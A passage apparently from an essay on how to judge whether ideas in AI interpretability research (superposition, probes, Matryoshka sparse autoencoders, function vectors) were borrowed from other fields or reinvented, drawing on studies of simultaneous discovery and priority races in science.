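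Collins and Kaiser both studied techniques that take practice, so their findings may not hold for a definition or formula that a reader can copy. Shai's experience suggests that both reading and personal contact can matter. A paper got him interested in computational mechanics, but he told Filan that he had never worked out how to apply it usefully. That changed once he was working with Riechers and Marzen.

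An author may also hardly remember the contact that mattered. Collins takes up the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that when only one link connects two groups, it is usually a weak one, such as an acquaintance. If an idea is new to a field, the field probably had little contact with its source, so the idea may well have arrived through a weak link. Gietelink Oldenziel's first message to Riechers was such a link. He later became a co-author, which left a record, but a single conversation at a conference could have had the same effect without leaving one.

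Researchers can also carry ideas with them when they move between fields. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They built a model to predict which research topics would occur together and which journals a paper would cite together, and counted a combination as surprising if the model gave it a low probability. They also measured how far the authors' earlier publications were from the journal that published each new paper. Biomedical papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. The chance of being highly cited rose more gradually with how unusual the authors' careers were, or how unusual a mix of backgrounds the team had.

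These are correlations among published papers, so they leave out the outsiders whose attempts failed. They also don't show that the successful outsiders used ideas from their old fields. But if the same pattern holds in interpretability, outsiders will have written a larger share of the famous advances than of the field's work as a whole. A coder who samples only famous advances could then overestimate the share of the field's ideas that were imported.

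### When everyone took the course

An author's training does little to distinguish borrowing from reinvention when the older idea is standard course material. The paper on belief states contains such an idea, because its update rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, the basic formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which nearly everyone who works on neural networks has met. When Filan pressed Riechers on what computational mechanics added to the theorem, part of the answer was a precise account of which pasts an observer can treat as the same. Riechers's PhD is good evidence that this part came from physics.

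The theorem itself can show how much difference this makes. Suppose the coder starts out thinking that borrowing and reinvention are equally likely, and then finds some fact E about an author's training. The probability of borrowing becomes

P(borrowed | E) = P(E | borrowed) / [P(E | borrowed) + P(E | reinvented)]

Here are three possible findings, with invented figures for how often each would turn up among borrowers and reinventors:

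| Finding | Among borrowers | Among reinventors | Probability of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A degree in a rare source field | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| No degree in that field | 60% | 98% | 38% |
| A standard course that covers the idea | 98% | 95% | 51% |

The course barely changes the coder's initial estimate of 50%. Unless a draft or the authors' own account provides more evidence, the coder should leave the case undetermined.

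The opposite mistake is to infer from a missing degree that an author did not know the idea. In this example, the lack of a degree lowers the probability of borrowing only to 38%, because many borrowers, including Shai, learn an idea in some other way. Shai's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a PhD from Caltech and over a decade of neuroscience but does not mention computational mechanics. A coder who relied on the profile would have missed the paper he read around 2016.

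Authors can also get access to another field's ideas through a co-author, which their own degrees would not reveal. For example, Bruno Olshausen, one of the neuroscientists behind sparse coding, co-wrote a paper on transformers. To show that authors had no access to an idea, a coder would need to show that they were nearly as isolated as scientific communities that had no contact with each other. Few people who work on neural networks are that isolated.

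## Judging credit that is assigned afterwards

Reference lists and CVs leave many cases unsettled, but somebody usually says later where the idea came from. These attributions come from authors looking back, critics who point to older work, and reviews that draw a parallel between two fields.

Only the authors can report what they had in mind. If they say they took an idea from somewhere, this is good evidence, because the admission reduces their credit for originality. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, for example, wrote that Anthropic's paper on superposition "inspired" their work on sparse autoencoders. A denial is weaker evidence, since people forget what they have read and may mistake a half-remembered idea for their own. Authors may also read the older work after they publish and then describe their own work in its terms, so a coder should date a recollection as carefully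 as a citation.

Critics can show that the older work existed, that it was public, and how much of the later idea it contains, but they usually can't show that the later researchers had read it. Critics also have an easier search than those researchers would have had, because they already know what the finished idea looks like.

A review can prove that two methods are mathematically the same, but not that one came from the other. It can also make later borrowing possible, since its readers can then draw on the older field's work.

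### The dispute over superposition

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that interpretability researchers in the safety community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. His longest example was their work on superposition and on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. He wrote that the established term for this was "entanglement", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had used in 2012 for representations that mix up the separate factors behind the data. A large literature on disentangling those factors followed.

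Casper also pointed to two more specific precedents. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described how a group of neurons can represent more items than it has neurons. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. They called words with several meanings "polysemous" and described the embedding of such a word as a superposition of its meanings.

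Of the three verbs in Casper's charge, "rename" and "reframe" imply that people already had the idea, and only "reinvent" implies that they came up with it independently. Casper himself thought that the early papers on polysemantic neurons, from 2017 and 2020, were written with knowledge of the entanglement literature, which one of them mentioned without a citation. His complaint about entanglement is therefore mostly about renaming, and the idea would count as borrowed if the papers drew on that literature.

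One commenter replied that two groups may reasonably work on the same idea under different names, because the names can mark different interpretations of it. The commenter also doubted that Casper had found an older paper on entanglement that made the same points with similar experiments. Casper answered that the separation had caused confusion and redundant work, but he did not name such a paper. The commenter then asked again for an example of someone claiming a result as new when it was already in another group's paper.

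Casper's evidence shows that the older work was public and overlapped with the new work. The reply doesn't refute this, but it challenges the inference from overlapping ideas to duplicated research. To show duplication, a critic would have to compare the experiments.

### What the superposition paper credits

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is at the centre of the dispute. Its first version appeared in September 2022, before Casper's criticism, and already said in its introduction that superposition "isn't a novel idea". It related superposition to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. It also drew a connection to distributed codes in neuroscience and deep learning, and cited Thorpe, Bengio and the mathematician David Donoho's 2006 paper on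 compressed sensing.

What they claimed as new was a demonstration. They generated artificial inputs from features that they had chosen themselves, each of which was zero with probability S. A small network then had to squeeze an input **x** into fewer dimensions and rebuild it:

**x**′ = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

Here W is the matrix that compresses the input, its transpose Wᵀ expands it again, **b** is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon. The features then interfered with each other slightly, but they were so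 rarely active together that the network gained more from storing extra features than it lost from the interference.

Elhage and colleagues list four differences from compressed sensing:

- Compressed sensing recovers the original numbers with general optimisation methods, while the toy network has only a single layer for it.
- In compressed sensing, sparsity is the number of non-zero entries. In the toy network it is the probability that an entry is zero.
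- Compressed sensing requires a measurement matrix with a particular structure. The toy network learns its own matrix and may ignore some inputs altogether.
- The toy network's features differ in importance, so it may give up on some to recover others more accurately.

These differences concern the experiment. For their theory, Elhage and colleagues took a result from compressed sensing and used it directly. To recover n numbers of which only k are non-zero, one needs at least on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. In the toy network about (1 − S)n features are active at once, so the number of dimensions m must satisfy

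m ≥ c · n(1 − S) log(1/(1 − S))

for some constant c. Setting c to 1 and using natural logarithms, purely for illustration, 100 dimensions could hold at most about 434 features at 90% sparsity and about 2,171 at 99%. The theorem that they apply dates from a 2010 paper by Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff, and their acknowledgements thank Piotr Indyk for discussing how the results might connect to his own field. This part of the paper is a direct borrowing with a lag of 12 years, and a coder can establish it without anybody's later testimony.

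### Credit added in a revision

The credit to Arora has a different history. In the first version, Elhage and colleagues trace superposition in neural networks to the study of polysemantic neurons and to a 2019 paper on storing several whole models in one set of weights, and they don't mention Arora. In a revised version, they name Arora's work as the earliest reference they know of. They also thank two people for pointing them to related work they "originally missed", but don't say which work.

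The citation of Arora first appears in a revision, so under the rule for such citations, a coder can infer little from it about where the idea came from. The revised text describes the research on polysemantic neurons as "in parallel" with Arora's, which amounts to a recollection that the two lines of research were separate.

Two facts count against complete separation. First, Arora's group had already used both "polysemous" and "superposition". The pair is stronger evidence of a link than either word alone, since linguists commonly use the first and physicists the second. Second, according to the revised version, Gabriel Goh extended Arora's idea to other kinds of embedding, and he also co-wrote the 2020 paper that proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. If he had done his work on embeddings by then, he already knew Arora's idea. That wouldn't prove the paper drew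 on it, so the origin of the hypothesis stays undetermined, but borrowing through Goh is a serious possibility.

In the revision, Elhage and colleagues also answer the charge of renaming more fully than they did in the first version. Research on disentanglement usually starts from a representation in which no direction is special, and tries to make each dimension stand for one factor. Individual neurons are already special directions, and many of them respond to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat polysemantic neurons as an anomaly and ask what causes them. The distinction is reasonable, but they drew it after publishing, so it supports the claim that the two questions differ more than it shows what they had in mind when they chose their terms.

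Chris Olah, one of the authors, returned to the neuroscience the following May. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) reworks Thorpe's example of neurons representing four shapes in four colours. A "local" code has one neuron for each of the 16 combinations. A second code has eight neurons, one for each shape and each colour, and a third uses only four neurons, with a different pattern across them for each combination. Thorpe arranged such codes on a scale from local to distributed.

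Olah argues that the scale mixes two strategies. The eight-neuron code uses composition, building each object from independent features, while the four-neuron code uses superposition, packing in more items than there are neurons. The two strategies compete for the same space because a code that must represent every combination of features has no patterns left over for extra features.

He doesn't claim that this distinction is new, and he asks readers to send him earlier work that draws it. A coder should record the note as a borrowing of Thorpe's example. The note adds little evidence about the 2022 paper, because that paper had already cited Thorpe and used the same shapes and colours.

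The lag to 2022 depends on which of these sources is chosen. It is 33 years from Thorpe, 16 from Donoho and six from Arora. Arora's work may not belong to another field, because it analyses representations that a model has learned, and the broad definition of interpretability includes such analysis.

### Merton's scale, turned into a test

In a late-1960s essay on the history of sociological theory, Robert K. Merton distinguished three grades of precedence. In a rediscovery, the earlier idea is the same as the later one or serves the same function. In an anticipation, the earlier idea overlaps with the later one, but its author did not draw the same implications from it. In an adumbration, the earlier text only vaguely foreshadows the later idea and contains almost none of its implications.

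Merton warned against "adumbrationism", the determined search for vague forerunners of every new idea. Someone who knows the new idea can read into an old sentence a precise meaning that no earlier reader would have found there. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead is credited with making the same point: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it."

A coder can turn the scale into a practical test by asking whether a competent reader of the older work, who had not seen the newer one, would have known how to carry out the newer one. The answer may differ for each part of an advance. For the toy experiment of 2022, the precedents in the dispute might come out like this:

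| Older work | What its reader would have | What the reader would still lack | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorpe (1989) | Codes for more items than neurons | How a network comes to learn such a code, and when | Adumbration |
| Donoho (2006) | Recovery of sparse data from few measurements | A network that learns its own compression | Anticipation |
| Bengio and colleagues (2012) | The goal of separating mixed factors | A reason why networks mix features in the first place | Adumbration |
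| Arora and colleagues (2016) | Embeddings as sums of several meanings | An experiment with known features and adjustable sparsity | Anticipation |

Another coder could reasonably rate Thorpe one step higher. If the claim were only that neurons can represent more items than there are neurons, Thorpe's text would be much closer to a full precedent. None of the four contains the experiment, and this absence supports the commenter's reply to Casper.

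If the test fails because no reader could have got the experiment from Thorpe, the paper did not get it from him either, even though it cites him. The coder still needs evidence of contact if the test passes.

### Reviews that find precursors

A review can make forerunners look closer to later work than they were, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) is an example. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues write that earlier research "can be understood from the perspective of our three-step approach". The steps are to assume that representations are linear, apply sparse coding, and check whether people can interpret the result. This is a useful way to organise a field, but as history it is open to Merton's objection, because it describes the older researchers as taking steps that nobody had set out at the time.

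Their table of precursors begins with Ritter and Kohonen, who in 1989 looked for meaningful concepts in statistics about which words occur together. They used a matrix decomposition followed by a self-organising map, a network that places similar items close to each other. A reader of their work would have found the goal, but no sparse code. The table also includes a 2017 study by Subramanian and colleagues, who applied a type of sparse autoencoder to word embeddings. A reader of that study would have known most of what was needed to try the method on other activations. A coder who weighted every row equally would treat a distant precursor the same as a near duplicate.

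Klindt and colleagues also credit the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky with a formal definition of superposition in 1990. In his definition, a network represents a combination of propositions by adding up their separate representations:

Ψ(p₁ and p₂) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂)

This property differs from the one in the 2022 paper. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents "pink" as (1, 0) and "elephant" as (0, 1). It represents a pink elephant as the sum, (1, 1), so it satisfies Smolensky's definition. But it has no superposition in the sense used by Elhage and colleagues, who require more features than dimensions. Smolensky's equation is closer to what they call linearity. A coder who relied on the shared word would have recorded a lag of 32 years for an idea that Smolensky's definition does not contain.

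Names can also mislead in the other direction, by crediting someone who came after the original discoverer. The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Stigler's law is itself an example, since he credited it to Merton. Georges Lemaître derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble, so a coder who dated the source by its name would be two years late. Astronomers had observed Halley's Comet since at least 240 BC, but it is named after Edmond Halley because he predicted its return. A coder could therefore rely on the name to credit the prediction, but not the first sighting.

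### Probes and the decoding of brain activity

Probes resemble a technique neuroscientists were already using in the early 2000s. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues showed that they could tell whether a person was looking at, say, a face or a house from the pattern of activity across part of the visual cortex. In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong worked out the orientation of a striped image from such patterns. Machine learning researchers began to do much the same with artificial networks in 2015 and 2016. The name comes from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2016 trained linear classifiers on each layer of image networks and called them probes.

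Anna Ivanova, John Hewitt and Noga Zaslavsky drew the parallel in 2021, in a paper on what neuroscience could teach researchers who use probes. They discussed two choices. The first is whether to predict a feature of the input from the network's activity or the activity from the feature. The second is how complex a relationship the probe can learn, which matters because a very flexible probe may work out the answer itself from information that the network holds only in a tangled form.

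"Probing artificial neural networks: insights from neuroscience" (2021) credits neuroscience with leading the way in the use of probes. The dates support this claim of priority, but it doesn't follow that Alain and Bengio got the idea from neuroscience. The abstract of their 2016 paper proposes probes as a way to monitor how suitable each layer's features are for classification, and mentions neither brains nor decoding. Even if the first probing papers cited a decoding study, that would show only that the researchers had access to the neuroscience.

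The decoding studies rank high on Merton's scale, at least for the basic method. A reader of them who thought of treating a network like a brain would have known how to train a classifier on its activations. But so would almost anyone who had taken a machine learning course. Machine learning researchers already trained simple classifiers on learned features to judge the features' quality, and this practice is a closer possible source than brain imaging. The right class for probes is therefore undetermined.

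If a coder found evidence of borrowing from Haxby, the lag to 2015 would be 14 years. The advice in the 2021 review is a separate case. Anyone who changed a probe's design because of that review borrowed from neuroscience, even if the inventors of probes did not.

### How much AI took from the study of the brain

The question of probes is part of a wider dispute about what artificial intelligence took from neuroscience. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Sam Gershman examined the historical claims and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction".

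Demis Hassabis and colleagues had taken the opposing view in 2017, arguing that neuroscience had contributed to AI and that a better understanding of biological brains could play "a vital role" in building intelligent machines. The second claim is a forecast, so Gershman's history can't refute it. On the first, *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, is closer to Hassabis's view. It describes machine learning as inspired in many ways by the brain's architecture, starting with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network.

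Part of the disagreement is over what counts as learning from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of networks of neurons. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that John von Neumann's 49-page report of 1945, which outlined the architecture of modern computers, cited only their paper, a founding work of computational neuroscience. Yet the historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that their framework was "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired.

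Both observations can be true. Computer scientists took an idea from people who were trying to explain the brain, and the idea was largely wrong about brains. Gershman asks whether discoveries about the brain drove AI, and a mistaken model is poor evidence that they did. A coder classifying imports only needs to know which field the idea came from, so an idea from a wrong theory still counts.

Gershman's conclusion is still a reason for caution when an interpretability method looks like an older one from neuroscience. But his history is mainly about how people build AI systems, and interpretability researchers may borrow more because explaining an existing network is closer to what neuroscientists do. Even then, the older method may not have started in neuroscience. Classifiers came from statistics and machine learning before neuroscientists trained them on brain scans, so if interpretability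 researchers did take probes from neuroscience, part of the idea had originally come from machine learning.

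## Testing for parallel invention

If researchers often arrive at the same idea separately, a likeness between two methods is weak evidence that one came from the other. Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 such coincidences in 1922, but Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like theirs prove only that independent discovery is possible. The compilers did not survey discoveries in general, so we can't tell from their lists how many discoveries had only one discoverer, or how common independent discovery is.

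### How often scientists repeat each other

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published a discovery before they could. According to the abstract of his 1974 report, *Competition in Science*, this had happened to more than 60% of respondents at least once, and about a third were worried that it might happen with their current work.

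Clancy estimates a rate per project from another question, to which about 1.2% of respondents answered that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. This fits the career figure reasonably well, since a scientist with that risk on each of 40 projects would have a 64% chance of being beaten to at least one. Both figures depend on what respondents counted as the same discovery.

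In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) relied on dated records instead. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The database keeps a deposit secret until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which a second team deposited the same or a similar protein before the first team's structure became public. The second team must then have finished its structure without seeing the first team's data.

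They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects. A deposited project had a 2.9% chance of losing a race. That figure leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything, so the full rate of duplicated effort is higher. On the other hand, few questions in interpretability are as well defined as the structure of a protein, which has one correct answer that two competent teams should both reach.

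Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, respondents put the chance that a competitor would publish it first at 27%, but the rate for comparable projects in the database was 8%. Researchers' general impressions are therefore a poor guide to how often others are about to publish the same thing.

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) come closer to measuring parallel import in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*. Evolutionary medicine combines evolutionary biology with medical research. They collected papers by people interested in the field and recorded the technical words, using 1991 to 2006 as a baseline. They then looked for words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011, in more than one paper in the same year. These words were new to the collection but not to science, so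 papers that introduced the same word in the same year may have brought in the same idea from outside.

Clancy reports that 3,488 new keywords appeared again in at least one later year. For 197 of these (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the keyword in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible, because the same author may have written several of the papers that introduced a keyword.

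Painter and colleagues examined five keywords that appeared in every later year: "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome". They counted papers as independent if they had no author in common and did not cite each other. Of the 22 papers that introduced the keywords, 19 passed this test, and the other three shared authors with another paper on the epigenome. The test would not detect influence through a conversation or a shared teacher.

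Papers can also share a word without sharing an idea. The papers that introduced "triglyceride" to the collection in 2009 included a study of rat lungs and one of the diet of adults in Samoa, which hardly contributed the same insight. Even the corrected figure of 2–3% may therefore overestimate parallel import.

### Letting citations identify the pairs

Historians have long argued over whether alleged multiples are really the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that Ogburn and Thomas, in their list, confused kinds of invention with individual inventions. For example, the telegraphs of Henry, Morse and Steinheil were different machines with the same name.

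Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, avoided this argument by leaving the judgement to other scientists. When two teams make the same discovery at about the same time, later authors tend to share the credit by citing both papers in the same brackets. Bikard wrote a program to find pairs of papers that were often cited this way, and his first dataset contained 578 simultaneous discoveries. Clancy reports that a later version found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The papers in a pair tended to have similar text, and journals often printed them back to back.

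That comes to one pair for about every 2,700 papers, but it is not the rate of independent discovery. A paper could qualify only if it had at least five citations and the program could read at least three papers that cited both it and the other paper in the pair. The method also misses cases in which the team that came second never published or attracted few citations.

Bikard drew on Susan Cozzens's study of the discovery of the opiate receptor. She found that scientists decide after the fact which contributions count as one discovery, based partly on public evidence that the teams worked independently and at the same time. Adjacent citations reflect this kind of later judgment, so they are good evidence that a field treats two teams as co-discoverers but weaker evidence that neither team learned from the other.

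### The chance that nobody else finds it

Clancy uses the rates to estimate how long an idea would wait for a second discoverer. Suppose that a project takes a year and that p is the chance of someone else publishing the idea in that time. If the first researcher drops the project and p stays the same, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within n years is

P(nobody) = (1 − p)ⁿ

At 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67%. The last column of the table uses the same formula to show how long that chance takes to fall to 50%.

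| Chance of discovery per year | Chance that nobody publishes within 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 |
| 2% | 67% | about 34 |
| 3% | 54% | about 23 |
| 10% | 12% | about 7 |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a project takes two years and the 2–3% risk covers the whole period, the chance that nobody publishes within 20 years rises to 74–82%. The yearly risk could also rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

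The calculation also treats all ideas alike, although researchers compete more for the promising ones. Stein (2021) found that protein structures judged in advance to have higher potential attracted more competition. In Hill and Stein's data, papers from races received about 26 citations in their first five years, compared with 17 for other papers. Clancy therefore suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of discovery each year, which leaves a 12% chance that it goes unpublished for 20 years. Ideas whose importance nobody can see beforehand are the most likely to go unpublished that long.

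A model by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, which Bikard recounts, shows that frequent multiples don't imply that discoveries are inevitable. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, about 264 apples will be in more than one hand, and about 368 will stay on the tree. With only 60 people, about 3% of the apples they found would be in more than one hand, close to the rates above, and 94% would stay on the tree. Scientists can see which discoveries look most promising, so more of them will pursue the same ones than the model predicts.

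### Communities that do not read each other

Clancy's rates come mostly from scientists who follow the same literature. When one of them publishes a result, others who might have rediscovered it usually read it and work on something else. People in another field may never see the result, so they can still reinvent the idea decades later, but they may also have less reason to look for it. The chance of reinvention across fields could therefore be higher or lower than 2–3% a year.

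Wars and political divisions offer some evidence about parallel invention. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, which split scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year until the war ended. If each side had gone on making the same discoveries, the titles should have stayed about as similar as before.

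The separation between Soviet and American mathematicians lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also summarises, describe the school that Andrei Kolmogorov built in Moscow. His student Vladimir Arnold solved Hilbert's thirteenth problem and opened a new branch of topology. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than expected for a community of their size.

In 1990 Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, said that one problem had stumped him for 20 years, even though he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When he asked the Soviet mathematician Reshetikhin, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. A large and skilled community had apparently failed to reinvent the answer for two decades, which Clancy's calculation suggests we should expect for many ideas.

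The case is less clear for the most important results. The collapse of the Soviet Union gave American mathematicians much better access to Soviet work, and they began to cite it more, but the total number of mathematics papers and the citations to them changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have crossed the Iron Curtain, or that mathematicians on both sides had found them independently.

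The natural language processing and mechanistic communities in interpretability were never as isolated from each other as researchers in Moscow and at Harvard, because both studied similar language models and could read the same machine learning papers. This made them more likely to reach the same ideas independently, but it also gave them more ways to borrow from a common source.

### Evidence about a particular pair

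A given pair of similar papers may not involve borrowing, even if independent discovery is rare. Suppose a field reinvents 3% of another field's ideas and borrows 1%. Three quarters of the ideas the two fields share would then be reinventions. To classify a pair, a coder needs evidence that would probably look different if one group had copied the other.

Dated drafts are the best place to start. In April 2013 a team at Leiden University deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein, a week after a team at the University of California, Irvine, had deposited the same complex. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden paper cites Irvine's and calls the arrangement of the proteins "essentially identical". Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine did and had deposited its structure before Irvine's was public, but someone who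 saw only the publications might think that Leiden had followed Irvine.

A third of the losing papers in Hill and Stein's study cite the winner. The share rises from below 14% when the two structures came out less than a month apart to 64% when the gap was more than eight months. Researchers who cite a rival may therefore still have worked independently, provided that a dated draft shows they already had the idea. Interpretability has no confidential database of finished projects, but conference submissions and code repository histories can serve the same purpose.

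Shared arbitrary choices, unusual notation and errors are also evidence of borrowing, because the problem itself gives no reason for them. If ten constants would work equally well, two papers have a one in ten chance of independently using the same one, and a one in a thousand chance of matching on three such choices. A shared mistake in a formula can be even stronger evidence.

These matches may come from a common source rather than from copying. Two groups may have used the same code library or learned the notation from the same paper. They may also have responded to the same prompt, such as an influential paper that described a problem and made a certain solution look natural. A coder should look for such a source before concluding that either group saw the other's work.

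Differences can also be evidence against copying. Some teams in Hill and Stein's data had collected their measurements but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams were more likely than those that had already deposited to use a technique that takes a known structure as a template. They were also less likely to put "structure" in their titles and more likely to use words such as "function" or "mechanism". Researchers who know about a rival's result seem to use it where it helps and shift their own claims away from it.

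If an older paper offers a short route to an idea and a later author takes a long one, the later author may well have been unaware of the paper. A different emphasis is weaker evidence of parallel invention, because an author who knew the paper would also have had a reason to change the emphasis.

### Two Matryoshka posts

In mid-December 2024 two posts appeared less than a week apart, each proposing a "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoder. Noa Nabeshima wrote one, and Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda wrote the other. Both aimed to fix a problem in large sparse autoencoders, where a general feature can fail to respond to some of the cases it should cover because more specific features represent them instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not respond to "short" because a feature for that one word already encodes its first letter.

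The solution is to train a series of nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. If **x** is the activation, **b** a constant, **d**ᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ(**x**) its strength, the autoencoder minimises

Σₘ ‖**x** − **b** − Σᵢ≤ₘ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ‖²

while keeping most features at zero. The outer sum runs over several dictionary sizes m. The first m features have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, which encourages them to stay general.

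The shared name has a common source, so it need not be a sign of copying. In May 2022 Aditya Kusupati and colleagues published *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, which describes a way to train embeddings so that the first few numbers work as a shorter embedding. Both designs were also prompted by the absorption problem, which David Chanin and colleagues described in September 2024. Nabeshima drew the dictionary sizes at random during training, while Bussmann's group fixed them in advance, and a copyist would have had little reason to change that detail.

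A few days would have been very little time to copy the idea, train the autoencoders and write up the results. But the dates don't rule out a conversation earlier that autumn, which would have left enough time. Bussmann, Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda published a joint paper in March 2025, so the groups were in contact by then, but that isn't evidence of what they knew of each other in December.

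The case is best classified as a parallel import. The two groups probably worked independently, though this is not certain. Kusupati's group was doing machine learning but was not trying to explain what networks compute, so its work falls outside interpretability. The lag is two years and seven months counted from the 2022 paper, or three months counted from the need date of September 2024. If one group had never heard of the older work, interpretability would have had the method less than a week later.

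### Function vectors and task vectors

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings. In October 2023 two groups reported that the model forms a compact internal representation of the task, and that researchers can move this representation into another prompt to make the model perform the task there. Eric Todd and colleagues posted *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* on 23 October, and Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson posted *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* the next day.

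The two groups' methods differ in ways that copying would not easily explain. Hendel's group took the whole activation from one layer at the last position of the prompt and patched it into a run without examples. Todd's group used causal mediation analysis to find the attention heads that carried the task, added up their average outputs and inserted the sum. They also formatted their examples differently.

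The dates also support independence. Hendel's paper appeared at a conference that took submissions over the summer, and Todd's at one with a late September deadline, so both groups had submitted their work before either preprint was public.

This is a parallel discovery, but neither a parallel import nor a reinvention, because no other field had already found these representations in language models. Causal mediation analysis came from outside, but interpretability researchers had imported it three years earlier. A coder should therefore count the finding as recombination within the field and give it no adoption lag. The name "task vector" doesn't help trace the finding's origin, because Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had used it in 2022 for something else, the change in a model's weights after training on a task.

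### One model for genes and documents

The third pair comes from outside interpretability, but the parts of its two models correspond unusually closely. In 2000 Jonathan Pritchard, Matthew Stephens and Peter Donnelly published a statistical model for inferring a person's or animal's mixed ancestry from genetic data. David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan presented latent Dirichlet allocation, a model for finding the topics in a collection of documents, at a conference in 2001 and in a journal article in 2003.

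| Population genetics | Topic modelling |
|---|---|
| Individual | Document |
| Ancestral population | Topic |
| Variant of a gene | Word |
| Share of ancestry from each population | Share of the document on each topic |

Under the topic model, the probability that the next word in a document is w is

P(w) = Σₖ θₖ βₖ,w

where θₖ is the share of topic k in the document and βₖ,w is the probability of the word within that topic. The genetic model gives the probability of variant a at position l in the genome as

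P(a at l) = Σₖ qₖ pₖ,l,a

where qₖ is the share of ancestry from population k and pₖ,l,a is the frequency of the variant at that position in that population. Both models use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertain proportions, for the shares θ and q. The main difference is that each position in the genome has its own set of variants, while every word in a document comes from the same vocabulary.

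Blei and colleagues did not cite the genetics paper in 2003, but a missing citation is only weak evidence of parallel invention. How they derived their model is better evidence. They started from a 1999 topic model by Thomas Hofmann, argued that it lacked an explanation of how a new document's topic shares arise, and added the Dirichlet distribution to supply one. Their notation and their method of fitting the model also differ from the geneticists'. Pritchard's group drew random samples of the unknown quantities, while Blei's group used a faster approximation. Both papers use the Dirichlet distribution, but this doesn't point to copying, because statisticians in both fields already used it for proportions.

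Blei's group therefore probably reinvented the model, although someone in the group could have heard of the genetic work. A coder who mistook the similarity for borrowing would record a lag of one year to the conference paper, or three years to the journal article, for an idea that probably never passed between the fields.

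## A worked case: sparse autoencoders

Unlike the geneticists and the topic modellers, who left almost no trace of contact, the people who brought sparse autoencoders into interpretability left plenty of evidence for a coder to examine, including reference lists, comments on each other's work and later remarks about who influenced whom. Even so, the evidence fits several adoption dates and more than one source field.

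### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

Sparse coding describes each item in a dataset as a sum of a few elements from a large set, called a dictionary. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the word "apple" as an example in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. A language model stores the word as a list of numbers, which sparse coding can split into 0.22 of a "mobile and IT" element, 0.16 of a "fruit" element, 0.09 of a "dessert" element and some others.

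Nobody tells the method what the elements are. It has to find both the elements **d**ᵢ and the amount aᵢ of each one, by making the following quantity as small as possible across the data points **x**:

‖**x** − Σ aᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the sum is a poor copy of **x**. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the amounts used, and λ sets its weight.

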